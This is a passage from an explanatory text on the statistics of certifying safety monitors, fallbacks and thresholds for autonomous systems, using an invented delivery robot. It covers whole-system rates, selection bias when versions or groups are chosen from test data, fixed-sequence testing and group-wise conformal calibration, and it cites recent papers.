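Declining to act protects people only if the fallback is safe when started from the state in which it takes over. In the maze, refusing an action made the ball brake, which was safe because nothing else was moving. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road may be in more danger than one that continues.

Control theory has a precise condition for a safe fallback. The designer specifies a set of resting states, such as standing still at the edge of the path, that contains no violations. The set must be *invariant* under the fallback, meaning that the system never leaves the set once the fallback has brought it there. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can reach a resting state from it within a fixed time without a violation on the way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a valid backup policy by this kind of invariance and a region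 from which the policy can recover.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it remains in one while the fallback is running. After one step, the rest of the planned path still leads to a resting state, and by invariance any further steps stay there. The monitor should therefore clear an action only if it avoids a collision and the fallback would still work afterwards. For the delivery robot, this means deciding before it leaves the kerb whether it can finish crossing the road.

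Mootz and colleagues need every refusal to lead to a safe fallback so that they can turn their bound on misses into a bound on leaving the recoverable set. The robot can then leave that set only by accepting a hazard. Their proof assumes that each action has one predictable result. When results are uncertain, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) requires the check to cover every state the system might reach under the fallback. For a robot among pedestrians, the check also requires assumptions about what the pedestrians might do.

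A learned fallback needs testing like any other learned policy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* tested five of them in a simulated overtaking task, each with its own filter to decide when it took over. They differed only in random seed. The original controller, which did not try to avoid other vehicles, had a violation in 46% of 50 runs. The five filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The filter with the widest safety margin, which handed over to its fallback most readily, had the worst result.

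According to the paper, this fallback had trained mostly on states close to danger and performed badly when it took over much earlier. Another possibility is that this filter and its fallback were poorly trained, since calibration gives the widest margin to the network that most overestimates safety. In either case, a more cautious threshold did not make the car safer. The researchers therefore also tested the complete system, counting every run that ended in a violation, whichever controller was active.

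The delivery robot needs the same kind of count. Its whole-system collision rate is 0.8% (8 in 1,000), with a 95% upper bound of 1.4%. The policy would have collided in 44 of the 400 declined deliveries, or 11%. If the fallback collided in more than 11% of those deliveries, the robot would be safer without the monitor. The false-claim rate would still be 1%, because it excludes everything that happens after the monitor declines.

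The whole-system rate should also include collisions that follow a human takeover. Suppose a remote operator takes over the 400 declined deliveries instead, and 12 end in a collision because the operator needs several seconds to understand the scene. The whole-system rate is then 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. A report that stops counting at the handover would show only 6 collisions. The developers should also report how long the operator took to gain control and how many takeovers there were, since an operator who can handle 40 requests a day may not be able to handle 400.

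Operator takeovers during cleared deliveries can hide the monitor's mistakes. If an operator intervenes just before a collision, the delivery appears safe in the log even though the monitor was wrong to clear it. Developers should count these interventions separately and, where possible, replay them in a simulator to see what the policy would have done without the takeover.

Like any safety figure, the whole-system rate should be reported with a completion figure. The fallback stopped the robot safely in 398 deliveries, but none of those orders arrived, so at most 594 of the 1,000 customers received their orders without a collision.

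### Comparing monitors at equal claim coverage

Suppose a second company offers a monitor for the same policy and advertises a false-claim rate of 0.3%, compared with 1.0% for the existing monitor. The new monitor's threshold clears only 30% of deliveries, so the two rates are not comparable. The developers can vary both thresholds and compare the monitors at the same claim coverage. These figures are invented.

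| Claim coverage | Existing monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 of 300 (0%) | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |
| 60% | 6 of 600 (1.0%) | 14 of 600 (2.3%) |
| 90% | 26 of 900 (2.9%) | 33 of 900 (3.7%) |
| 100% | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |

The second monitor looked better only because it cleared fewer deliveries. At 60% claim coverage, it had more than twice as many false claims as the first (14 collisions against 6), although the difference could be partly due to chance.

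Plotting the false-claim rate against claim coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*. Its right-hand end is the policy's violation rate with no monitor. A monitor that cleared deliveries at random would give a flat line at 5%, while a perfect one would stay at zero until 95% claim coverage and then rise to 5%. The distance between a monitor's curve and the flat line shows how well it separates safe deliveries from unsafe ones. The left-hand end is the least certain because it depends on few claims. Even with no collisions in 100 cleared deliveries, the upper bound on the false-claim rate is 3.0%.

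Which monitor is best can depend on the threshold. In the maze experiment, at a target miss rate of 0.2%, the filter with a separate safety network refused 28% of safe actions, while the filter on the ordinary world model refused 67%. At the more lenient target of 20%, both refused about 4%, so a comparison at that setting alone would have shown no difference.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this gives too much weight to failures in the cases the system trusts most. Among 1,000 deliveries ranked from most to least trusted, a collision in the first adds about 11 times as much to the area as a collision in the 500th. They propose plotting the joint rate instead, which reduces the ratio to about 2. This changed the ranking of methods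 on five of their six datasets. An area is useful for developing new monitors, but a deployed robot uses one threshold, so a customer needs the rates at that threshold.

A customer can also set a minimum claim coverage and a maximum error rate in advance. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates a classifier to meet both, counting errors only among accepted cases. For the delivery robot, the contract might require claim coverage of at least 50% and a false-claim rate of at most 2%, so a monitor could not pass by declining nearly everything.

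## Which data may set the thresholds and pick the policy?

A monitor can meet a contract's requirements of 50% claim coverage and a 2% false-claim rate by luck. If the developers try many thresholds and policy versions on the same 1,000 test deliveries, one combination may pass even if none is good enough.

### Choices that leak into the figure

Any choice that the developers make because of the test results can lower the reported figure without making the robot safer.

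| Choice | How it could lower the delivery robot's reported collision rate |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Test every version saved during training and report the one with the fewest collisions |
| Training seed | Retrain with several seeds and report the luckiest |
| Monitor threshold | Tighten it until the last few collisions fall among the declined deliveries |
| Definition of a violation | Stop counting slow contacts after seeing that most collisions were slow |
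| Excluded episodes | Blame 10 of the 50 collisions on simulator glitches and drop them |
| Simulator settings | Rerun the test with drier paving or more cautious pedestrians |
| Stopping time | End the test just after a long run without a collision |

The way developers divide cases into groups can leak too.

Some of these choices can be justified. For example, a simulator glitch is a fair reason to drop an episode. But developers who look for glitches only in the 50 collisions will miss those in collision-free runs, such as one in which the robot passed straight through a bin. They need to write the exclusion rule before the test and apply it to all 1,000 episodes.

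Four versions, three thresholds and two definitions of a collision give 24 possible figures, and a developer can pick the best one without feeling dishonest.

### The best of twenty

Suppose the developers save 20 versions of the driving policy, and every version has a true violation rate of 5%. They test each one on its own 100 episodes. A single version has a 3.7% chance of showing no more than one violation, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

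1 − (1 − 0.037)^20 ≈ 53%

One violation in 100 episodes gives an ordinary 95% upper bound of 4.7%, which is below the true rate. For a version chosen in advance, the bound would be too low in 3.7% of tests, within the 5% that a 95% bound allows. For the best of 20 versions, it would be too low in 53% of tests, because the best version has only 1.4 violations per 100 episodes on average.

A fresh test removes this bias, because the developers did not use the new episodes to choose the version. In 1,000 new episodes, the chosen version should have about 50 violations, which gives an upper bound of 6.3% on the violation rate. The developers must leave the original 100 episodes out of that count.

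Picking a version is still worthwhile when the versions really differ, as they can in reinforcement learning, where training can make a policy worse as well as better. According to Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), researchers usually report either the last version or the best of those they evaluated during training, and both can be much worse than the best version that training produced. They recommend choosing on separate validation runs, within a limit on computation.

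*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, shows how much a reported success rate can depend on which versions of a policy are counted. Each training run produced about 20 versions, each tested on 100 episodes. Reporting the best version instead of the average of the last five raised the success rate by 5.5 percentage points for one training method and 13.6 for another. Luck explains only part of the gap. On the dishwasher-closing task, one method's success rate peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%, a drop far too large to be chance. The benchmark reports the average of the last five because that rule was fixed in advance. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the average doesn't describe any single version that a customer could install.

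The bias can also be small. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to develop new reinforcement-learning algorithms and retests the winners for nine tasks. Seven scored lower than when they were selected, by at most 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale, and two scored higher. A subtler choice in the same paper concerns the number of seeds. On one task, where each run either succeeds or fails completely, an early test with three seeds happened to include two failures. The reported result uses ten seeds for both the new algorithm and its baseline, and is much better. Ten seeds are clearly preferable for such an erratic task, but there would have been no reason to run more if the first three had all succeeded.

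*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) handled the choice of version well. The researchers were repairing a compressed robot policy and chose the version that succeeded in 24 of 36 selection scenes. They locked that choice before running any held-out scenes, and the chosen version then succeeded in 18 of 36. The versions saved just before and after it succeeded in 20 and 21, but the paper reports 18 as its result. The drop from 24 may not be due only to luck in the selection, because the researchers had used recordings from the selection scenes as training data for the repair.

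### Ten episodes to choose, a thousand to measure

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) also separated policy selection from evaluation, on a larger scale. They compared eight training methods on two simulated tasks: keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a drone through a loop under a ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds. For each seed, they used ten episodes to choose one saved version of the policy, then evaluated it on 1,000 episodes, making 10,000 evaluation episodes per method.

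Their own method had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either task. By the rule of three, the 1,000 episodes for each frozen policy give an upper bound of 0.3% on its violation rate. The 0.03% bound from all 10,000 episodes applies to a policy picked at random from the ten.

They also reported all ten seeds, which matters for the weaker methods. On the drone task, an older method called constrained policy optimisation was safe in 70% of episodes overall, but the interval for a typical seed ran from 33% to 100%. This suggests that some seeds were safe in almost every episode, so a paper that reported only its best seed could have shown nearly perfect safety.

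Ten episodes are too few to rank versions by how often they commit a rare violation. A version with a 5% violation rate has a 60% chance of completing all ten without a violation. Choosing a poor version makes the final policy worse, but it doesn't bias the reported figure, because that figure comes from running the chosen version for 1,000 episodes.

A larger selection set improves the choice itself. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a way to find the right size. The researchers ran several agents from 100 fixed starting conditions and checked how many were needed to distinguish a typical improvement from luck. Fifty were enough for average reward, but comparing violation rates takes many more. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% violation rate from a 2.5% one requires about 700 episodes per version.

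### Freezing the plan

Developers can keep the results from influencing their choice of analysis by writing the analysis down first. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides an example from image restoration rather than control. It studies a system that cleans up factory inspection images before a defect detector examines them. Like the delivery robot's monitor, the system can decline, in which case a person reviews the image. The system passes only if the upper bounds on two error rates are both at most 15%, with a joint confidence of 90%.

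Their frozen protocol had one rule for setting the threshold, which was to take the loosest value at which both observed error rates on the tuning images were at most half the limit. They then applied exact binomial bounds to a separate set of certification images, and only one of five training seeds passed.

After seeing this result, they tried two other rules.

| Rule for setting the threshold on tuning images | Seeds that passed |
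|---|---|
| Observed error rates at most half the limit (frozen plan) | 1 of 5 |
| Observed error rates at most the limit itself | 0 of 5 |
| Upper bounds on the error rates at most the limit | 2 of 5 |

The third rule looks better than the planned one, but Yang and Wang label the comparison exploratory and don't recommend a rule from it, because they had already seen the certification results. The second rule fails because a threshold tuned to sit right at the limit leaves no room for the margin that a confidence bound adds.

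They also warn against picking a seed because it passed. Each seed's certificate has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, but if a user may pick any passing seed out of five, that limit rises to 50%. The valid alternatives are to fix one seed in advance, to divide the 10% among all five, or to test the chosen seed on new images.

People who already know a dataset can write a plan that suits it, even without meaning to, so freezing the plan does not rule out bias. Yang and Wang disclose that all 4,591 images had appeared in an earlier study of theirs, and they did not register their plan with an outside body. The delivery robot's developers would have the same problem if they had spent months debugging on the order log that supplies the test deliveries. They could reduce it by reserving part of the log from the start and giving the customer a dated copy of the plan.

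### Choosing a threshold and keeping a guarantee

Sometimes developers want to compare many thresholds on the same calibration data and still have a guarantee for the one they choose. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, do this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis. For the delivery robot's monitor and a 2% limit on the false-claim rate, the steps are:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
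2. For each threshold, assume that its false-claim rate is above 2%.
3. Calculate a *p-value*, which here is the chance of seeing so few false claims if the rate were exactly 2%. A small p-value is evidence that the rate is lower.
4. Accept thresholds by a rule that keeps the chance of accepting any bad one below 5%.

Accepting every threshold with a p-value below 5% would not satisfy the last step. If N bad thresholds are tested independently, each with an error rate of δ, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − (1 − δ)^N (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). For eight bad thresholds tested at 5%, that is 34%.

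The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, applies the union bound and divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so each threshold needs much stronger evidence.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing the 5%. The developers test the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5%. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. The table shows invented results from running the policy in the simulator on 1,000 new calibration deliveries.

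| Deliveries cleared | False claims | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.018 | Pass |
| 300 | 0 | 0.002 | Pass |
| 400 | 1 | 0.003 | Pass |
| 500 | 3 | 0.010 | Pass |
| 600 | 6 | 0.044 | Pass |
| 700 | 11 | 0.26 | Fail, so stop |
| 800 | – | – | Not tested |
| 900 | – | – | Not tested |

The developers use the threshold that clears 600 deliveries. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.006, and the loosest threshold that meets this requirement clears only 400. The evidence is weak that the threshold clearing 700 has a true false-claim rate below 2%, though a developer who looked only at the observed rate of 1.6% (11 false claims in 700) might choose it.

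The developers don't need to divide the 5% error probability among the tests, because they stop at the first threshold that fails. They can end up with a threshold whose true false-claim rate is above 2% only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

This argument holds for any order that the developers fix without using the calibration data, but with a bad order the procedure may accept no thresholds. Suppose the list had started with a threshold that clears 100 deliveries. Even with no false claims, its p-value would be 0.13, so the procedure would stop immediately. The developers can use the tuning set to find a sensible starting point. They can also start from several points in the list and divide the 5% among them.

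Unlike conformal risk control, Learn then Test doesn't require the false-claim rate to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Its guarantee also covers all the accepted thresholds at once, so the developers can choose among them with the same data, for example by taking the one that completes the most orders.

Developers can also use the procedure to choose a policy version. They use the tuning set to rank the 20 versions from most to least promising, then test them in that order on calibration episodes.

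### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* applies fixed-sequence testing to the recorded runs a policy learns from. In its simulated tasks, a run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. The researchers first train a network on pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip is safer. The network scores every recorded run, and the procedure keeps those above some threshold. A policy then learns to imitate the remaining runs.

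To set the threshold, the researchers draw 200 runs at random from the pool and label each as over budget or not. They want at most 25% of the selected runs to be unsafe, and accept a 10% chance of certifying a selection that misses this target. They test 12 thresholds in order, from the one that keeps the top-scoring 15% of runs to the one that keeps the top 70%.

The pool is finite and the size of each selection is known, so the test can be exact. Suppose a selection has N runs, of which m have labels and k of those are unsafe. Let U be the smallest number of unsafe runs that would put the selection over 25%. The p-value is the chance of finding k or fewer unsafe runs among m drawn without replacement:

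p = Σ C(U, i) · C(N − U, m − i) / C(N, m), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

This is the *hypergeometric* distribution, the counterpart of the binomial for draws without replacement. In a hypothetical pool of 2,000 runs, the top 15% is 300 runs, so U is 76. About 30 of the 200 labels fall in this selection, and the first test passes if at most 4 of those 30 runs are unsafe.

If the first test fails, the procedure certifies no threshold and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. It issued certificates on four of fifteen tasks. To check the guarantee, the researchers redrew the labels 2,000 times in each of many settings. In at most 7.8% of draws, the procedure certified a selection that missed the target, which is within the guaranteed limit of 10%.

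More labels would not have prevented refusals on three of the nine tasks that the researchers examined most closely, because more than 25% of even the top-scoring 15% of runs were unsafe. On other tasks, 200 labels were too few. A 50% chance of a certificate required about 140 labels on one navigation task, about 500 on a running task with a speed limit, and more than 3,200 on a swimming task.

As in the robot example, fixed-sequence testing certified a selection more often than the Bonferroni correction did, in 65% of draws versus 30% on the same navigation task.

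The certificate doesn't cover the trained policy, which can far exceed its cost budget even when the selected runs meet the safety target. On the swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the target, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The procedure had not certified that selection. Even policies trained on data with every unsafe run removed exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks. On another task, with a budget of 25, three of five training seeds produced policies with average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1.

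The opposite error is also possible. Policies stayed within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, but eight of those twelve had no certificate. One reason is that the label counts a run with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as completely unsafe.

To test the policies themselves, the researchers ran each one for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an upper bound on its average cost. The bound was within budget for every seed on ten of the fifteen tasks. These tests are stronger evidence for deployment than the certificate on the data, although the certificate is available before any policy exists.

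### When certificates are rare

The 10% error limit in *Certified Safety Curation* applies to the chance that the procedure issues a certificate *and* the selection misses its target. Someone who holds a certificate needs a different probability, the chance that the selection misses its target *given* that a certificate was issued. As with the joint rate and the false-claim rate, dividing converts one into the other:

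P(wrong | certified) ≤ 10% / P(certified)

The table shows the results for four tasks when the researchers repeated the draw of 200 labels.

| Task | Draws that led to a certificate | Certified and wrong | Share of certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The 10% guarantee holds on all four tasks, yet every certificate issued for PointGoal2 and Ant was wrong. No threshold met the target on those two tasks, so only misleading draws led to certificates.

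*Certified Safety Curation* therefore proposes reporting three numbers: the threshold, an estimate of how often the procedure would issue a certificate on this task, and an upper bound on the chance that the certificate is wrong. The procedure issues a certificate exactly when its first test passes, so the second number can be estimated from the share of unsafe runs among the already collected labels in the top 15% alone. The third number is 10% divided by a cautious version of this estimate.

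The researchers checked the third number on 40 combinations of task and seed. It was a valid bound in all 24 where at least a tenth of draws led to a certificate, but in only one of the other 16. In the 15 failures, certificates were very rare and the estimated rate was three to thirteen times too high.

The three numbers are therefore least reliable when a certificate is most likely to be wrong, and a developer who holds a certificate may not be able to tell, because the estimate relies on the same labels that passed the test. In the invented pool, a developer who found 4 unsafe runs among 30, the most the test allows, would estimate a roughly even chance of passing again, whether the task was easy or hopeless. The published averages of the estimate separate easy tasks from hard ones better than this developer's estimate does, because they include draws that led to no certificate. The safest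 check is a second set of labels drawn from the chosen selection.

### When every trial is expensive

Holding data back is little trouble in a simulator but a serious burden on a real robot. If each delivery takes five minutes, the 299 violation-free episodes needed to show a violation rate below 1% take about 25 hours, and the developers can't use any of them to improve the robot first.

Splitting data between training and calibration can sacrifice less than expected. In one experiment, *Certified Safety Curation* dropped the clip comparisons and used 100 of the 200 labels to train the scoring network, leaving 100 for calibration. It issued certificates in 9% of runs, compared with 11% when all 200 labels were available for calibration. Using all 200 for training produced policies that were about as safe, but left no labels for certification.

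Developers can use the same data to choose and to report if they correct for the number of options they compared. This works well for thresholds, because one set of recorded deliveries can score all of them, but comparing policy versions takes many more episodes because each version needs its own runs. To show a rate below 1% for whichever of 20 versions looks best, the Bonferroni correction requires 597 clean episodes per version, or 11,940 in total. Choosing a version with 100 episodes each and then testing it on 299 new ones takes 2,299. Any correction also depends on a complete count of the options, including those that the developers tried and abandoned.

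If developers keep testing new versions until one passes, they need to correct for the number of attempts, even if each test uses new episodes. Suppose they test ten versions that are all just above the limit, each with a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. If they plan for up to ten attempts and allow a 0.5% chance of a false pass for each, the total chance stays below 5%, but each attempt needs 528 episodes without a failure instead of 299.

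An outside tester can use the same 528 scenes for all ten attempts, as long as the developers hear only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Repeated failures give the developers no detail to tune against, so the 0.5% limit for each attempt still holds. If the tester also reveals which scenes ended in a collision, the developers can fix the policy for those scenes alone, and the guarantee no longer holds.

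*Cross-fitting* uses every episode both to set the threshold and to test it. The developers divide 1,000 recorded deliveries into five parts, set the monitor's threshold on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The combined result uses all 1,000 deliveries, but it averages over five slightly different thresholds, and the robot will use a sixth, set on all the data. The five results also depend on each other because their tuning data overlap, so the exact binomial bound no longer strictly applies. Cross-fitting saves little when applied to the policy itself, because the developers must train five policies and run each on the robot.

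A *reusable holdout* limits how much the developers can learn from the test data. They send each question, such as the violation rate of a new version, to a program that holds the test set. If the answers from the tuning set and the test set are close, the program returns the tuning-set answer. Otherwise, it returns the test-set answer with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single episode. With 300 episodes, one collision changes the rate by 0.33 percentage points, so noise several times that size would obscure a 1% violation rate. The method therefore needs a very large test set. Developers are likely to have one only in a simulator, where they could generate new episodes instead.

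Developers who have few real episodes can make as many choices as possible in simulation and save the real episodes for the final test. The version that does best in the simulator may not be the best on real pavements, but the real episodes will still give an unbiased estimate of its violation rate.

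## Why must the test data not choose the groups?

Even an unbiased figure from an untouched test set is an average, which can hide a group of cases far more dangerous than the rest. The delivery robot's monitor cleared 600 of 1,000 deliveries, and 6 of those 600 ended in a collision. Suppose that 500 of the cleared deliveries took place by day and 100 by night. These counts are again invented.

| | Deliveries | Cleared | Claim coverage | False claims | False-claim rate | 95% upper bound |
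|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 500 | 63% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Night | 200 | 100 | 50% | 5 | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The overall rate of 1% is not accurate for either day or night. A clearance at night is 25 times as likely to be wrong as one by day, and a customer who wants the robot for late food orders should expect a rate near 5%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If false claims were equally common by day and by night, only about one test in 1,600 would have five or more of its six false claims at night.

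Each bound in the table has 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident in the day and night bounds together, the developers can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the night bound to 11.3%. All these calculations assume that the developers decided to compare day with night before seeing any results.

### The luckiest of ten regions

Suppose the developers divide the campus into ten regions and run the policy, without a monitor, on 60 test deliveries in each. The true collision rate is 5% everywhere. Any one region has a 4.6% chance of showing no collisions (0.95^60), so the chance that at least one region does is

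1 − (1 − 0.046)^10 ≈ 38%

For 0 collisions in 60 deliveries, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 4.9%. A developer who then claims "at most 4.9% around the library" is wrong, because the library region is no safer than the others. Picking the luckiest result makes the bound fail far more often than the stated 5%, as it does when picking the best of 20 policy versions.

If the ten regions were fixed before the test, the developers can use the Bonferroni correction, which allows each region a 0.5% chance of error. The bound for a region with no collisions is then 8.5%, and they can quote it for whichever region they like.

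This correction requires a count of the possible groups, which does not exist when the developers draw group boundaries on a map of the collisions. The policy completed 950 of the 1,000 simulated deliveries without a collision. A sufficiently convoluted rule could put exactly those 950 in one group, and the ordinary upper bound on that group's collision rate would be 0.3%.

Chance can also make a region look dangerous. There is a 26% chance that at least one of the ten regions shows seven or more collisions, a rate of about 12%. If the developers spend a month on that region and test it again, the rate will probably fall even if their work achieved nothing.

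Developers can also hide a bad group by merging it with a good one. Suppose a contract allows a false-claim rate of at most 2% at night, and the robot's rate is 5 in 100, or 5%. If the developers move the start of "night" from 8 p.m. to 3 p.m., they might add 250 afternoon deliveries with no collisions. The night rate would then fall to 5 in 350, or 1.4%, although the robot drives no better in the dark.

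Medicine has a famous warning about groups like these. ISIS-2 tested aspirin and another drug in more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the *Lancet*'s editors wanted to publish a table of results by subgroup, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by star sign. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (EBCTCG), reproduces the figures for deaths in the first five weeks.

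| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

(The source prints 564 instead of 654, but the totals show this is a misprint.) Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, yet it appears useless for Libras and Geminis. EBCTCG gives a second example from an earlier trial, which tested the drug atenolol. In the first two days, deaths fell by 71% among Leos and by an average of 24% among the other signs. Over the first week, only Scorpios had a significant benefit.

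There is no reason to think star signs change how aspirin works, so the sensible estimate for a Libra is the overall result. A robot's developers can't dismiss groups as easily, because conditions such as darkness do affect cameras. They need to examine groups with a method that would not have reported a false effect for Libras.

### A separate bound for each group

The robot's 40-centimetre error bound came from 99 calibration deliveries. Suppose 80 of those were by day and 19 by night, and all four errors above 40 centimetres occurred at night. The bound was then too small for 4 of the 19 night deliveries, or 21%, even though its miscoverage averages 5% overall.

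*Mondrian* conformal prediction applies the ranking rule separately within each group. At a 5% miscoverage level, the error bound for the day is the 77th smallest of the 80 errors, say 30 centimetres, and the bound for the night is the largest of the 19, say 85 centimetres. The robot must therefore keep farther from obstacles at night than by day.

*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) tests this idea on a simulated marble in a tilting maze. The method predicts a region that should contain the marble's next position at least 90% of the time. A marble rolling freely is harder to predict than one pressed against a wall, so one threshold for all cases does badly.

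| Where the marble ends up | Miscoverage, one threshold | Miscoverage, thresholds by group |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 23.6% | 10.0% |
| Along a wall | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| In a corner | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| All cases | 10.0% | 9.8% |

These groups depend on where the marble *will* be, which nobody knows when making the prediction. The method therefore applies the threshold for each possible group and joins the resulting regions. The joined regions were about 40% larger on average than those from the single threshold.

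Accurate miscoverage rates in every group don't guarantee a good controller. In the central part of the maze, a planner using the grouped regions reached the goal in 90% of 30 runs, compared with 3% for the single threshold. But a variant whose group rates were almost as accurate succeeded in only 7%. Marques and colleagues suggest that its more irregular regions were harder to plan with. Their guarantee also covers only one step of motion at a time.

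Mondrian calibration requires a grouping rule that does not depend on the calibration data, and this condition is easy to break. Within a group fixed in advance, the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the ranking argument still works. But if the developers draw a group's boundary around calibration cases with small errors, the next delivery to fall inside it will tend to have a larger error, because it was not selected for having a small one. The same problem arises when developers use test data to choose the groups for a violation rate.

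### How small can a group be?

Each group needs enough data to support its own bound. The next table gives the minimum number of cases per group. The minimums for the false-claim rates apply when the cleared test deliveries include no collisions.

| Promise for each group | One group | Each of ten groups, all bounds holding together |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage of 5%, averaged over calibration sets | 19 | 19 |
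| True miscoverage at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 59 | 104 |
| False-claim rate at most 2%, with 95% confidence | 149 | 263 |
| False-claim rate at most 1%, with 95% confidence | 299 | 528 |

The first row needs no correction for ten groups because it promises only an average within each group.

In a random test, the rarest group determines how many deliveries are needed in total. If rainy nights make up 2% of cleared deliveries, the developers would need about 13,000 cleared deliveries to expect 263 on rainy nights. In a simulator, they can generate rainy nights directly, as in rare-event simulation, and then weight each group's rate by its normal share of deliveries to get the overall rate (5/6 × 0.2% + 1/6 × 5% = 1% for day and night).

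No method can avoid the minimum of 19 calibration cases without using information from outside the group. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a group has ten calibration cases and one new case, and exactly one of the eleven has an enormous error while the rest have tiny ones. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case has the enormous error with probability 1 in 11, or 9%. A method that gives a finite bound after seeing ten tiny errors would therefore fail too often, so it must give an infinite bound.

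Groups just above the minimum size can still get overly conservative bounds. With 38 calibration cases, the developers have to use the largest error as the bound, which gives an average miscoverage of 2.6%. With a 39th case, they could use the second largest, which gives exactly 5%.

Taken to its limit, this argument rules out a guarantee for each individual delivery, which many customers want. If every delivery has a unique combination of light, weather and pedestrians, a group defined by that exact combination contains no calibration cases. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, cite three earlier papers for the theorem that useful prediction sets with a guarantee at every individual point are generally impossible without further assumptions about the distribution of cases. A developer could assume, for instance, that errors change only gradually as the light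 fades, so that similar deliveries provide evidence about each other, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. Without such an assumption, "this delivery has a 1% risk" can only describe some group of deliveries that includes it.

### Letting an algorithm draw the boundaries

People may not know where a system's errors are largest, so it can make sense to learn the groups from data. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* for a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used the first version of the method described earlier, in which an algorithm divides a vehicle's states into regions and each region gets its own bound on perception error. The bounds determine the *reachable set*, all the states the car could be in at a given step. Smaller sets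 make it easier to prove that the car stays safe.

The search prefers divisions with small bounds in the places the car visits most, especially early in a run, because early uncertainty grows. Such a search would exploit lucky calibration data if it could. The formal definition of the problem mentions only one calibration dataset, used for both the regions and the bounds, which would break the condition for Mondrian calibration. The experiment kept the two apart:

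- 500 runs chose the regions.
- 1,500 other runs set the error bound in each region.
- 2,000 further runs tested the result.

The largest reachable set had a size of 0.115 with seven learned regions, 0.203 with seven equal regions, and 0.225 with an existing method whose bounds vary with time.

Some selection remained, because Waite and colleagues tried 24 combinations of search algorithm, objective and number of regions, and highlighted the one with the smallest reachable sets. Each combination's bounds came from calibration runs, so chance in that data may have made the highlighted sets slightly smaller. The follow-up paper by Geng and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. With seven regions, the errors stayed within their bounds throughout 95.2% of the 2,000 test runs, against a target of 95%.

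The follow-up also tried several ways of dividing the time-based method's data, which made the comparison fairer. It added a small racing car, for which it used 1,000 runs to choose the regions and another 1,000 to set the bounds.

| | Learned regions | Best time-based result |
|---|---|---|
| Car on hill: total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Car on hill: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
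| Racing car: total size of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The gain was 21% for the car on the hill but only 0.5% for the racing car. The racing car's regions also let the tool verify that the car stayed about a centimetre farther from the walls, and the errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5% of test runs, compared with 94.6% for the time-based method. Learned regions can therefore be valid and useful, but the benefit varies a lot between systems.

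Some regions contain no recorded data, and Geng and colleagues merge each of these with the neighbour that has the lowest error bound. This gives the least-tested states the most optimistic bound available. The merging is compatible with the guarantee if it uses only the runs used to choose the regions, but not if it relies on the final calibration bounds.

For the marble, Marques and colleagues also split the calibration data, using 70% to train a decision tree that defined the groups and the other 30% to set the thresholds. The delivery robot's developers could similarly use an algorithm to search the tuning set for dangerous combinations of light, speed and pavement width, then finalize the groups before calibration.

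### Groups that calibration never saw

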